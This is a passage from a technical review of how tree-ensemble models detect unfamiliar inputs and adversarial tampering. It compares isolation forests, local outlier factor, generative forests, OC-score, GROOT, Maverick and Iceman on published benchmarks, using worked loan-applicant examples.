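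With 256 examples, trees usually stop after 8 splits. If the leaf still holds *m* examples, the method adds *c*(*m*) to the path length, which estimates how many more splits it would take to separate them. An input that reaches a leaf of ten examples after 8 splits therefore has a path length of 8 + 3.9, or about 12.

The method works best when the unusual example is in the training sample. If the sample includes D's record, incomes range from 20 to 70,000, and a random split on income separates D from everyone else more than 99.9% of the time. Without that record, no tree has an income threshold above 80, so D follows the same path as an applicant with the highest recorded income. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025) identifies this problem with inputs that were not used to build the trees.

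Applicant C is also hard to isolate. After a split on income separates the two groups, C is in the branch with the high earners, who have been in their jobs for 10 to 15 years. That branch has no threshold between 2 and 10 years, so C follows the same path as a high earner with the shortest time in the job. Examples at the edge of a group usually have somewhat shorter paths than those in the middle, so C's score is only slightly raised.

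Local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses distances instead of trees. It compares the density of data around an input with the density around its nearest neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{density}(o)}{\text{density}(x)}$$

Here *N_k*(*x*) is the set of the *k* nearest training examples, and the density at a point is the inverse of its average distance to its own neighbours. The full method also sets a minimum for each distance so that very close neighbours don't distort the result. If an applicant's average distance to the neighbours is 10 and the neighbours' average distance to their own neighbours is 2, the densities are 0.1 and 0.5 and the score is 5, compared with about 1 for ordinary inputs.

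Distances keep growing beyond the edge of the data, so local outlier factor can detect both C and D. But it needs sensibly scaled features. If the bank measured income in pounds, differences of thousands of pounds would outweigh differences of a few years in the job. Isolation forests don't have this problem, since rescaling a feature doesn't change how likely a random split is to separate two examples. Researchers have also applied both methods to adversarial inputs.

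Isolation forests and Breiman and Cutler's measure often identify different outliers. Kuchar applied both to data about films and found that 2,239 of 4,724 outliers (47.4%) were the same. He suggests that isolation forests find extreme single values, while proximities find unusual combinations of values. That is plausible, but the films had no labels for true anomalies, so the overlap can't confirm his explanation or show which method was right.

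### Forests trained to separate real data from synthetic

A random forest normally needs at least two classes. Breiman and Cutler trained one without labels by treating the real data as one class and creating a synthetic second class of the same size. They drew each synthetic value at random from the real values of that feature, independently of the other features. If the features are income and time in the job, for example, the synthetic data have the same distribution of each but no relation between the two.

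In the bank's case, about 50 of the 200 synthetic applicants have each of the four combinations of high or low income with long or short time in the job. No real applicants have a high income and a short time in the job, so the forest gives C a probability near 0 of being real. There are 100 real applicants and about 50 synthetic ones with a high income and a long time in the job, so an ordinary high earner gets a probability of about 2/3. A tree has to split on both income and time in the job to find this difference.

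The forest's error rate shows how much it has learned about relations between features. Here the best possible error rate is 25%, because 100 of the 400 applicants are synthetic but look real. According to Breiman and Cutler, an error rate of 40% or more means that relations between the features don't matter much. A forest with an error rate that high has little basis for recognising anything unusual.

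Another approach draws the synthetic values evenly from the whole range of each feature. Harvey, Rosaler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Random Forest*, argue that this suits anomaly detection better, because an anomaly may lie in a feature unrelated to the others. A forest can learn which values of such a feature are rare by comparing the real data with evenly spread data. It can't learn this from shuffled data, because shuffling leaves the feature's distribution unchanged.

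Harvey and colleagues first compared the distances that two kinds of forest learn between points in a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. A forest with completely random splits roughly preserved ordinary distances, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A forest trained against evenly spread data preserved them less closely, with a correlation of 0.77. It pulled the central points together and pushed the outermost 10% further away, which should make outliers easier to find.

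They then took five random samples of 1,000 records from each of 26 datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks. They calculated distances from RF-GAP proximities and scored each record by its median distance to the most central half of the data. The forest trained against evenly spread data had a median rank of third among 15 detectors, which included isolation forests and local outlier factor. It did significantly better than the forest with random splits, and a forest trained against shuffled data did significantly worse. The same scoring rule applied to ordinary distances performed about as well as the random splits, so the improvement came from the distances the forest had learned.

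However, the forest was significantly better than only about half of the other detectors, even with a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. On a sample of handwritten nines with 10% fours mixed in, its AUC was 0.76, against 0.75 for an isolation forest. The researchers also excluded 21 of the benchmark's 47 datasets, some because they were small and others because the labelled anomalies were too common or did not seem truly anomalous. On the excluded datasets, they found almost no significant differences between detectors. On the excluded skin dataset, the forest had an AUC of 0.35 and a nearest-neighbour detector had 0.72.

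The experiments also tested outlier detection, because the anomalies were among the training records. Evenly spread synthetic data don't extend past the highest real value, so a forest trained without D's record still has no income threshold above 80. In the bank's data, real applicants fill the top of the income range, so D would look real. If few real applicants had incomes near the top of the range, the outermost leaves would contain mostly synthetic applicants and D would look synthetic.

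Including D would spread the synthetic incomes between 20 and 70,000, with more than 99.9% of them above 80, so the forest would learn almost nothing about the region where real applicants are. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that extreme values could have this effect, but they did not test it. They suggest setting the range by upper and lower percentiles instead of the highest and lowest values.

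### Turning a forest into a density model

A generative forest estimates how densely the training data are packed around an input while still working as a classifier. Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020), in *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests*, start with an ordinary trained forest and replace the constant in each leaf with a joint distribution of the features and the class. In the simplest version, each numerical feature in a leaf has a normal distribution fitted to the training examples there, and the features are independent of one another within the leaf. For numerical features, the density at *x* is

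$$p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{n_i(x)}{n} \prod_{k} p_{i,k}(x_k)$$

where *M* is the number of trees, *n* is the number of training examples, *n_i*(*x*) is the number in the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *i*, and *p_{i,k}* is the density of feature *k* in that leaf. An input with a low *p*(*x*) is unfamiliar.

In the trees that split on income, C reaches the high earners' leaf. Their average time in the job is 12.5 years with a standard deviation of 1.4, so C's 2 years are more than seven standard deviations below that. In the other trees, C reaches the low earners' leaf, and C's income is almost seven standard deviations above their average. The forest's density at C is about 50 billion times lower than at the centre of the high earners' group. D's density is lower still, because the normal distribution keeps falling beyond the last threshold.

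Correia and colleagues tested this on wines. They trained on 70% of either the white or the red wines, then measured how well different scores separated unseen wines of that colour from wines of the other colour. The table gives the AUC.

| Score | Trained on white wine | Trained on red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest: largest class probability | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
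| Generative forest | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A kernel density estimate places a small bell-shaped curve on each training example and adds the curves together. It did as well as the generative forest without using any trees, so the result supports modelling density but not using a forest to do it. The generative forest's practical advantage is that one model provides both the class and the density. The test is easy, since the two colours of wine evidently have different measurements.

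An input's density doesn't determine how certain the forest is about its class. Correia and colleagues measured certainty by how far they could change the model's parameters without changing its prediction. They describe a handwritten 9 with an incomplete loop as common but hard to tell from a 4, so it has a high density and an uncertain class. A misshapen digit can have a low density but a predicted class that hardly depends on the parameters, and they advise against trusting the forest's confidence in such cases.

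Because a generative forest assumes independence within each leaf, it can miss a rare combination of features if separating the common combinations did not improve the trees' predictions. Suppose that both groups of applicants had repaid, and that the only defaulters were other people with missed payments. If the trees split only on missed payments, both groups share a leaf, where the average income is 50 and the average time in the job is 7.5 years. C is about one standard deviation from each average, as is a typical high earner, so the forest gives the two nearly the same density.

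### Features that hide novelty

The table shows which scores would identify C and D as unfamiliar if neither was in the training data. The middle column is for a forest in which every tree splits on income and none splits on time in the job.

| Score | Applicant C | C, if the classifier ignores time in the job | Applicant D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Yes | No | No |
| Proximity in the classifier's trees | Yes | No | No |
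| Isolation forest | Slightly raised | Slightly raised | Slightly raised |
| Local outlier factor, features scaled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forest trained against synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generative forest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Local outlier factor does well here because there are only two features and both matter. Irrelevant features weaken it. Suppose the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance between two ordinary inputs is then twice the number of features. With two features, that distance is 4, while an input that is 5 standard deviations from the average in one feature has an average squared distance of 28 from ordinary inputs. With 100 features, the figures are 200 and 224, so the difference is easy to miss.

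Isolation forests have the same weakness for another reason. Even if D's record is in the training sample, a tree has to split on income to isolate it quickly. With 100 features, the chance that at least one of the 8 splits on a path uses income is about 8%.

Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, in *PIDForest*, try to avoid this by assuming that a few feature values are enough to distinguish an anomaly from most other examples. They score an example by the sparsest box that contains it. A box that covers incomes from 81 to 70,000 and puts no limit on the other features would contain only D, however many other features there were.

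Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, varied four properties of the benchmarks: the difficulty of the anomalies, how common they were, how closely they clustered, and the irrelevant features in the data. These properties affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did, so a detector's rank on one set of benchmarks is a weak guide to its performance on data with different properties.

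The classifier's own trees are less affected by irrelevant features, because training chooses splits that help predict the label. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (2026) describes proximities based on shared leaves as emphasising structure relevant to the task over geometry that does not depend on the labels. However, if no tree splits on a feature, even an impossible value for that feature leaves the votes and proximities unchanged, as the middle column of the table shows.

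Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, derive a similar trade-off mathematically. They consider a distance that uses only the directions in the data that separate the known classes. Under their assumptions, shifts in columns unrelated to the label inflate an ordinary distance but don't affect this one. But if an unknown class differs from the known ones only in those columns, the restricted distance has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. Their method therefore combines both distances.

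### New groups and new classes

A bank should not reject every unfamiliar input. If it opens a branch in a new region, its applicants may differ from those in the records but still repay or default for the usual reasons. An application under an invented identity belongs to a missing class, and the bank should reject it. Wu and colleagues studied how well detectors separate these cases, using 14 tables in which every test record came from a group, such as a person or a period, that was absent from the training data. In each table, they withheld one class and tested how well the detectors found it.

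Their main interest was tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained on many data tables and predict from labelled examples without further training. The confidence scores in the table below come from one such model, TabPFN v2. The first two columns give the mean AUC over the data tables, and the last gives the lowest AUC on any data table with new groups.

| Detector | Known classes from familiar groups | Known classes from new groups | Worst table |
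|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.131 |
| Isolation forest | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.414 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.740 | 0.665 | 0.313 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.786 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.488 |

Confidence was the weakest score, and it was sometimes higher for unseen classes than for known ones. On a table of gestures, the model's median confidence was 0.51 for known classes from new groups but 0.76 for the class it had never seen. An ordinary distance detected that class well, with an AUC of 0.87. However, distances also tend to be high for harmless records from new groups. Isolation forests lost little accuracy when the groups were new, but they were less accurate than nearest-neighbour distances on both new and familiar groups.

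Wu and colleagues' method, CCD, estimates how records of known classes should score when they come from a new group. It removes one set of groups at a time from the labelled examples and scores those groups using the rest. It then adjusts three distances and the model's confidence relative to these reference scores, and combines them. A record scores high only if it is more unusual than an ordinary record from an unseen group.

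CCD's mean AUC was 0.074 higher than that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to be less sensitive to new groups, and CCD outperformed it on 12 of the 14 tables. Its lead of 0.069 over the best existing detector, an unsupervised use of TabPFN, was not statistically significant. On its worst table, CCD did slightly worse than chance.

The study did not include a random forest. The closest model it tested was CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting. When the known classes came from new groups, the AUC of CatBoost's confidence score fell by 0.051, compared with 0.085 for TabPFN. A forest could use the same kind of reference, but it would have to be retrained to remove a group, whereas a tabular foundation model only needs a different set of examples.

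## Do the leaves an input reaches reveal tampering?

A vote share records how many trees chose each class, but not which leaves led to that choice. An input's output configuration is the ordered list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Devos and colleagues suspected that attacks produce unusual lists even when the votes look normal, and in 2023 they built a detector called OC-score on this idea. It separated attacks from ordinary inputs better than four other detectors, especially when the model was confident in the wrong class. However, the simulated attacks were not designed to evade it.

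### Counting the differences

OC-score compares a new input with a reference set, which normally holds every training example that the forest classifies correctly. The forest first predicts a class *ŷ* for the input *x*. The score is the number of trees in which *x* and the most similar reference example of that class reach different leaves:

$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{x' \in R_{\hat y}} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\ell_m(x) \neq \ell_m(x')\big]$$

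Here *M* is the number of trees, ℓ_*m*(*x*) is the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *m*, and *R_ŷ* contains the reference examples of class *ŷ*. Each term is 1 if the two leaves differ and 0 if they match, and the total is the Hamming distance. The forest withholds its prediction when the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a forest of five trees predicts "repay" for a new applicant, and the reference set contains three repayers. The numbers in the table only label the leaves, so leaf 3 is no closer to leaf 4 than to leaf 1.

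| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | |
| Repayer 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Repayer 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Repayer 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each repayer differs from the applicant in three trees, so the score is 3 out of a possible 5. In trees 1 and 5, the applicant reaches leaves that none of the repayers reached. But the score can be above zero even when every leaf is familiar, because no repayer may have the same combination of leaves. An applicant with the leaves (2, 4, 2, 3, 3) would share each leaf with at least one repayer but differ from every repayer in two trees, so the score would be 2.

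OC-score can be computed from proximity, the fraction of trees in which two inputs share a leaf. It equals *M* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the input's highest proximity to any reference example of the predicted class. In the example, *p* is 0.4, so the score is 5 × 0.6 = 3.

Breiman and Cutler's outlier measure adds up squared proximities over a whole class, whereas OC-score uses only the nearest example. A small group of unusual but honest applicants can therefore have low scores, as long as the reference set includes someone like them. But a single odd training example can also lower the score of an attack that resembles it.

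Like proximity, OC-score can miss extreme values. For example, the mistyped income of 10,000 has a score of 0 in the forest that splits only on income.

### Why most configurations are empty

A forest has far more possible output configurations than training examples. Devos and colleagues counted them for small boosted ensembles trained on California house prices (eight features and about 20,600 records). With trees of depth 5 or less, six trees had 62,248 possible configurations, seven had 173,826 and eight had 385,214. Even if every record had its own configuration, the records would cover only about 5% of the eight-tree ensemble's configurations. The main experiments used ensembles of 50 to 100 trees.

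Adding trees increases the number of possible leaf combinations because each tree divides the feature space differently. When a new tree's boundary cuts through a region where all inputs reached the same leaves in the earlier trees, one combination becomes two. Many combinations remain impossible. For example, no applicant can reach both a leaf that requires an income below 30 and one that requires an income above 50. Eight trees with 32 leaves each would have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations if every leaf could occur with every leaf of the other trees, but only 385,214 are possible.

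These counts show that attacks could produce configurations absent from the training data, but not that they do. Ordinary inputs may also have new configurations, so OC-score counts differences instead of checking for an exact match.

*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), an earlier version of the work, split the idea into two hypotheses. The first is that a small adversarial change produces a large change in the output configuration. The second is that the resulting configuration is unlike those in the training data.

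The researchers tested the first hypothesis by altering 100 correctly classified inputs in two ways, and repeated this five times. One alteration was adversarial and changed the predicted class. The other was random, but it changed the same number of features and its largest change to any feature was the same size. The adversarial alterations generally changed many more of the leaves an input reached. The gap was smaller on data with few features, where a random change is more likely to affect a feature that many trees use.

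This comparison supports only the first hypothesis, because it measured each altered input's distance from its own original. An altered input can be far from its original and still be close to another training example. Evidence for the second hypothesis has to come from the OC-scores.

### What the theorem proves

Devos and colleagues also proved a theorem about the score. Every output configuration *o* has a box, the set of inputs that reach exactly those leaves. The probability of the configuration is the chance that an ordinary input *X* falls in that box:

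$$P(o) = P\big(X \in \text{box}(o)\big)$$

A configuration is unlikely if this probability is below some small ε. The theorem states that, on average, ordinary inputs with unlikely configurations have higher OC-scores than ordinary inputs with other configurations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{OC-score}(X) \mid P(o_X) < \varepsilon\big] \; > \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{OC-score}(X) \mid P(o_X) \geq \varepsilon\big]$$

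Here *o_X* is the configuration of *X*, and the average also covers the random choice of reference set.

One of the proof's two assumptions is that no two splits in the ensemble are identical. This can easily fail for data with yes-or-no features, because each such feature allows only one split and several trees may use it.

The other assumption is that adversarial inputs have unusual configurations, which are both unlikely and isolated. For any number of differences *w*, an ordinary example is no more likely to fall within *w* differences of an unusual configuration than within *w* differences of a more common one.

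This definition already contains most of the conclusion. Let *q_w* be the chance that a randomly drawn reference example is within *w* differences of the new input. With *n* independent reference examples, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{OC-score}] = \sum_{w=0}^{M-1} (1 - q_w)^n$$

If *q_w* is smaller for every *w*, the expected score must be larger. Suppose there are 1,000 reference examples, and each has a 1% chance of being within ten differences of a common configuration. The chance that none is that close is about 0.004%. If each example's chance is only 0.01% for an unusual configuration, the chance that none is that close is about 90%.

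The theorem therefore links rare configurations to high scores, but it only assumes that attacks produce rare configurations. The inputs on both sides of the inequality come from the ordinary data distribution. A fraudster who copies a real repayer's figures exactly reaches the same leaves and gets a score of 0. Because the theorem compares only averages, it doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

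### Forests trained to resist attacks

The experiments covered ordinary random forests, boosted trees and forests trained with GROOT, a method that makes them harder to evade. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced GROOT, which changes how a tree chooses its splits.

An ordinary tree often chooses the split with the lowest Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of the examples belong to one class, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the group is pure and 0.5 when it is evenly mixed. A split's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes.

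GROOT assumes that an attacker will move examples across the threshold to raise this score as much as possible, so it chooses the split whose worst-case score is lowest. The defender specifies how far and in which direction each feature can move, and whether the attacker controls one class or both. For example, a bank might assume that only likely defaulters falsify their applications.

Suppose the bank has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. A split at five years in the current job separates them perfectly, but 50 of the defaulters are close enough to the threshold to cross it by overstating their time in the job. A split on income, which the bank verifies, leaves 10 people from each class on the wrong side. The table gives the scores, where lower is better.

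| Split | Ordinary score | Worst case, all 50 cross | Worst case, 10 cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Verified income | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An ordinary tree splits on time in the job. GROOT splits on income if it assumes that all 50 defaulters will cheat. The setting ρ is the fraction of movable examples that the attacker moves. With ρ at 0.2, only 10 defaulters move and GROOT also splits on time in the job. After choosing a split, GROOT moves the affected examples to the other side before it grows the next level, so later splits also account for the attack.

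This protection reduces accuracy. In the 2022 tests by Devos and colleagues, GROOT forests were less accurate than ordinary forests on all eight datasets, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. But on seven of them, the smallest input change that altered the model's answer was larger for GROOT forests. On a dataset of spam emails, the median size of this change rose from 0.0026 to 0.05, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

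### Four attacks on eight datasets

In their 2023 experiment, Devos and colleagues trained all three kinds of ensemble on eight datasets with 8 to 784 features. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing. Each test set contained 2,000 ordinary inputs and 2,000 adversarial ones, 500 from each of four attacks.

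Two of the attacks search for the nearest misclassified input, and a third searches for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed distance. These three use the structure of the trees. The fourth makes random changes and needs only the model's outputs.

The table gives the AUC for random forests. Ambiguity is high when the votes are evenly split. Isolation forests and local outlier factor compare the input with the training data without using the classifier.

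| Dataset | OC-score | Ambiguity | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Electricity | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Woodland types | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Particle physics | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Handwritten 2s and 4s | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
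| Pullovers and coats | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Web spam | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

OC-score had the highest AUC on every dataset. The general anomaly detectors did much worse, which suggests that most of the attacks stood out only in how the forest divided up the original features, not as outliers in the features themselves. This is the best evidence for the second hypothesis, at least for these four attacks.

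Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed ML-LOO for neural networks that classify images. The method replaces one feature at a time with a fixed value, usually 0, and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. If a model gives "repay" a probability of 0.8, and setting three features to 0 in turn gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, the falls are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Yang and colleagues found that these falls were more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones.

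The spread also did not reliably identify confident attacks, so they extended the method to the network's middle layers. The extended version learns from example attacks how to combine the spreads from different layers. A forest has no such layers, so Devos and colleagues could use only the simpler version.

ML-LOO worked well on the digits but did worse than chance on five of the eight datasets. One possible reason is that setting a feature to 0 blanks a pixel in an image but gives a feature in a scaled table its lowest recorded value. For example, setting an applicant's income to the minimum gives the model a strong reason to predict "default" instead of removing the information about income. Devos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

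### Confident and unconfident attacks

Results differ greatly between attacks, which the averages hide. The two searches for the nearest misclassified input usually produce inputs that the model classifies with low confidence, while the other two attacks usually produce inputs that it classifies with high confidence. The next table gives the mean AUC for each group.

| Detector | Forest, low confidence | Forest, high confidence | Boosted, low confidence | Boosted, high confidence | GROOT, low confidence | GROOT, high confidence |
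|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

For random forests, OC-score and ambiguity performed equally well on low-confidence attacks. This is because, in a forest that counts votes, each leaf determines its tree's vote, so two inputs whose totals differ by *k* votes must reach different leaves in at least *k* trees. Suppose an attack wins 51 of 100 votes for "repay" and nearly all correctly classified repayers have at least 90. The attack then differs from each of those repayers in at least 39 trees. Only a repayer closer to the decision boundary could give the attack a score below 39.

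A confident attack can have the same vote share as an ordinary input, so ambiguity can't distinguish the two, but the attack's combination of leaves may still be unusual. If an altered loan application shares leaves only with salaried employees in 50 trees and only with pensioners in the other 50, every tree may still vote "repay". Its ambiguity is then 0, but its OC-score is at least 50.

Ambiguity can even rank genuine inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. On phoneme, a five-feature dataset used in the 2022 tests, Devos and colleagues found a mean ambiguity of 0.017 for ordinary inputs and 0.68 for the closest adversarial inputs. For adversarial inputs that could move up to five times the median minimum distance, it was only 0.008, meaning the model was more certain about these attacks than about genuine data.

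OC-score's overall lead therefore depends on the mix of attacks, half of which were high-confidence attacks. Against attacks that stop just across the decision boundary, ambiguity works as well as OC-score or better, and it needs no reference set.

Local outlier factor came closer to OC-score on confident attacks against GROOT, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.93. A robust model forces the attacker to make larger changes, which turn some of the altered inputs into ordinary outliers. OC-score still helped, so robust training and detection can complement each other. The test used equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs, so it gives little indication of how many false alarms an operator would face when attacks are rare.

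The detector was also fairly fast. Scoring an input took less than 0.2 milliseconds on six of the eight datasets. Using only a tenth of the reference examples lowered the AUC slightly and cut the time on the woodland data by 97%.

### Using the same lists to recognise unfamiliar batches

Adversarial inputs tend to reach different leaves from ordinary inputs, but inputs from far outside the training data may all reach the same leaves. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, use these shared leaves to judge whole batches of new inputs. They average the proportion of leaves that differ between pairs of inputs in the batch, and treat the batch as out-of-distribution if the average is low.

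Ordinary applicants fall on both sides of the trees' thresholds, so they reach many different leaves. If a hundred incomes were mistyped as thousands of times too large, they would all fall above every income threshold. In a forest that uses only income, each would get an OC-score of 0, while the batch method would flag the batch because they all reach the same leaves.

Shen and colleagues compared three tabular training datasets with batches from other datasets or artificial noise, and the AUC ranged from 0.974 to 1.00 across 12 comparisons. These tests were easy because a batch from an unrelated dataset differs from the training data in many ways.

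One of their theorems is also too strong. It states that inputs always share their leaves if the region they occupy, with any gaps filled in, doesn't overlap the corresponding region for the training data. But a split on income can still send applicants to different leaves, even if they have all been in their jobs longer than anyone in the training data. The method is also a poor fit for a reject option that must judge one application at a time.

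### Maverick

OC-score normally searches the whole reference set for each new input, which can be too slow for some uses. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) replaces the search with a neural network. The resulting system, Maverick, protects tree ensembles that detect malicious messages on a vehicle's internal network. On the faster version of the standard network, a detector has about 112 microseconds to process each message.

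Maverick uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The autoencoder trains on the lists of leaves that correctly classified training examples reach, so it should reproduce common lists accurately and unusual ones poorly. Maverick uses the reproduction error as the suspicion score. A set of smaller autoencoders then estimates what kind of attack a flagged message was before the attacker altered it.

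The first test used messages from a 2019 Ford and a forest of 254 trees, and the second used messages from a 2021 Genesis G80 and 254 boosted trees. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained a substitute model on separate data and used it to generate adversarial messages. The table compares Maverick with OC-score.

| | Ford, random forest | Genesis, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score: mean AUC | 1.000 | 1.000 |
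| Maverick: mean AUC | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| OC-score: mean time | 6,299 microseconds | 31,539 microseconds |
| Maverick: mean time | 74 microseconds | 56 microseconds |

Maverick was about 85 times faster on the forest and met the time limit for both vehicles. Training the autoencoder took 21 to 199 minutes, but this happens before the system goes into use.

The near-perfect detection is harder to interpret. The original models also classified unaltered messages perfectly, to three decimal places, so these datasets may simply be easy. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani don't report how many of the adversarial messages that fooled the substitute also fooled the protected models. They also don't report OC-score's speed with a smaller reference set. If its time fell in proportion, using a tenth of the examples would cut the forest's time to about 630 microseconds. That would be too slow for the faster network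 but fast enough for the slower one, which allows 896 microseconds.

### Is Maverick equivalent to OC-score?

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Maverick as mathematically equivalent to OC-score. Their proof concerns an error measure that treats any difference above 1 as exactly 1. For two lists of leaf numbers *u* and *v* from *M* trees, the measure is

$$\text{error}(u,v) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\big(|u_m - v_m|,\, 1\big)\right)^2}$$

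Leaf numbers are whole numbers, so each term in the sum is 0 or 1. The sum is therefore the Hamming distance, and the measure is that distance divided by √*M*. In the five-tree example, it would be 3/√5, or about 1.34. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so up to this point the two scores are equivalent.

However, the proof compares each input with its nearest reference configuration, while Maverick compares it with the autoencoder's output, which need not match any reference configuration or even consist of whole numbers. If the true leaf is 3 and the autoencoder returns 2.6, the error for that tree is 0.4, whereas the Hamming distance only counts whether the leaves match. No theorem guarantees that the autoencoder reproduces lists from ordinary inputs better than lists from attacks, so the evidence for this has to come from the experiments.

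The reference sets also differ, because OC-score uses only examples of the predicted class while Maverick's autoencoder learns from both classes. Suppose an alteration switches just enough leaves to change the forest's narrow majority vote. The new set of leaves may be far from every example of the wrong class but close to examples of the original class. OC-score would then be high, while the distance to the nearest reference example of either class would be low.

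Another problem is that the proof relies on the lemma that an ordinary input is always closer to its nearest reference configuration than an adversarial input is to its own. The lemma is based on the work of Devos and colleagues, who assumed that attacks use unusual configurations and then proved a result about average scores. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani treat that assumption as a fact about every pair of ordinary and adversarial inputs. If the lemma were true, OC-score would have an AUC of 1 on every dataset, but for random forests its AUC was 0.91 on the particle-physics data and 0.92 on house prices.

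### Iceman

The same researchers, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, had taken a different approach in 2024. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* presents Iceman, which looks for places where an attack could succeed rather than for unusual leaves. It starts from examples that the model classifies correctly and assumes that an attacker can change each feature by a limited amount. A verification tool called VoTE then searches the space around each example for all the "counterexample regions", where the model gives a different answer.

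Iceman stores the regions as ranges of values for each feature. It scores a new input by checking which of its feature values fall within those ranges, giving more weight to features that matter more to the model. It doesn't search a reference set, and it was 5 to 115 times faster than OC-score. Building the regions took 33 to 155 minutes.

Storing ranges separately for each feature loses information about how the features combine. One region might cover low incomes with long-held jobs, and another high incomes with new jobs. An applicant with a high income and a long-held job would fall within the stored ranges for both features without being in either region. An output configuration records such combinations, at least where the trees split on them.

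Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on four datasets, using equal numbers of adversarial inputs and randomly chosen test inputs. They compared it with OC-score and with GROOT, which replaced the original model in this comparison. The table shows the AUCs they reported.

| Data and original model | Iceman | OC-score | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network floods, 50 boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
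| Connected devices, 25 boosted trees | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Messages from a Hyundai, forest of 50 trees | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Messages from a Ford, forest of 25 trees | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

OC-score matched Iceman on two datasets and failed on the other two, but these figures probably don't measure the same thing as the AUCs from Devos and colleagues. On the network floods, OC-score had a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 67% and an accuracy of 50%. If the positives were the altered inputs, which made up half the test set, accuracy would have been about two-thirds. An accuracy of 50% implies that only a quarter of the inputs were positive. The figures therefore seem to describe the final classification as "attack" or "benign", after each defence has tried to correct it, rather than how well the defence separated altered inputs from unaltered ones.

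The Ford result is also hard to reconcile with the Maverick test, where OC-score scored 1.000 on the same dataset. The forest had 254 trees in that test and only 25 in this one. A smaller forest has fewer possible configurations and gives a coarser score, which may make OC-score less useful. But the two papers also used different attack procedures and may have measured success differently. No experiment has varied only the number of trees, so the cause is unclear.

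The comparison also favoured Iceman. VoTE found Iceman's counterexample regions and also helped to generate the attacks, so the defence and the attacks were based on the same weaknesses. The researchers tuned the thresholds of both detectors to give the best results in the experiment, which an operator could not do for an unknown attack.

### Did any of the tests use an adaptive attacker?

None of these tests used an attacker who tried to evade the detector. Three of the four attacks in the OC-score experiment had full access to the trees, but they aimed only to make the model give a wrong answer, either with the smallest change or with high confidence. The attacker in the Maverick test knew the type of model and its features but worked with a substitute model, and the search did not take the autoencoder's error into account. The attacks on Iceman targeted only the original classifier.

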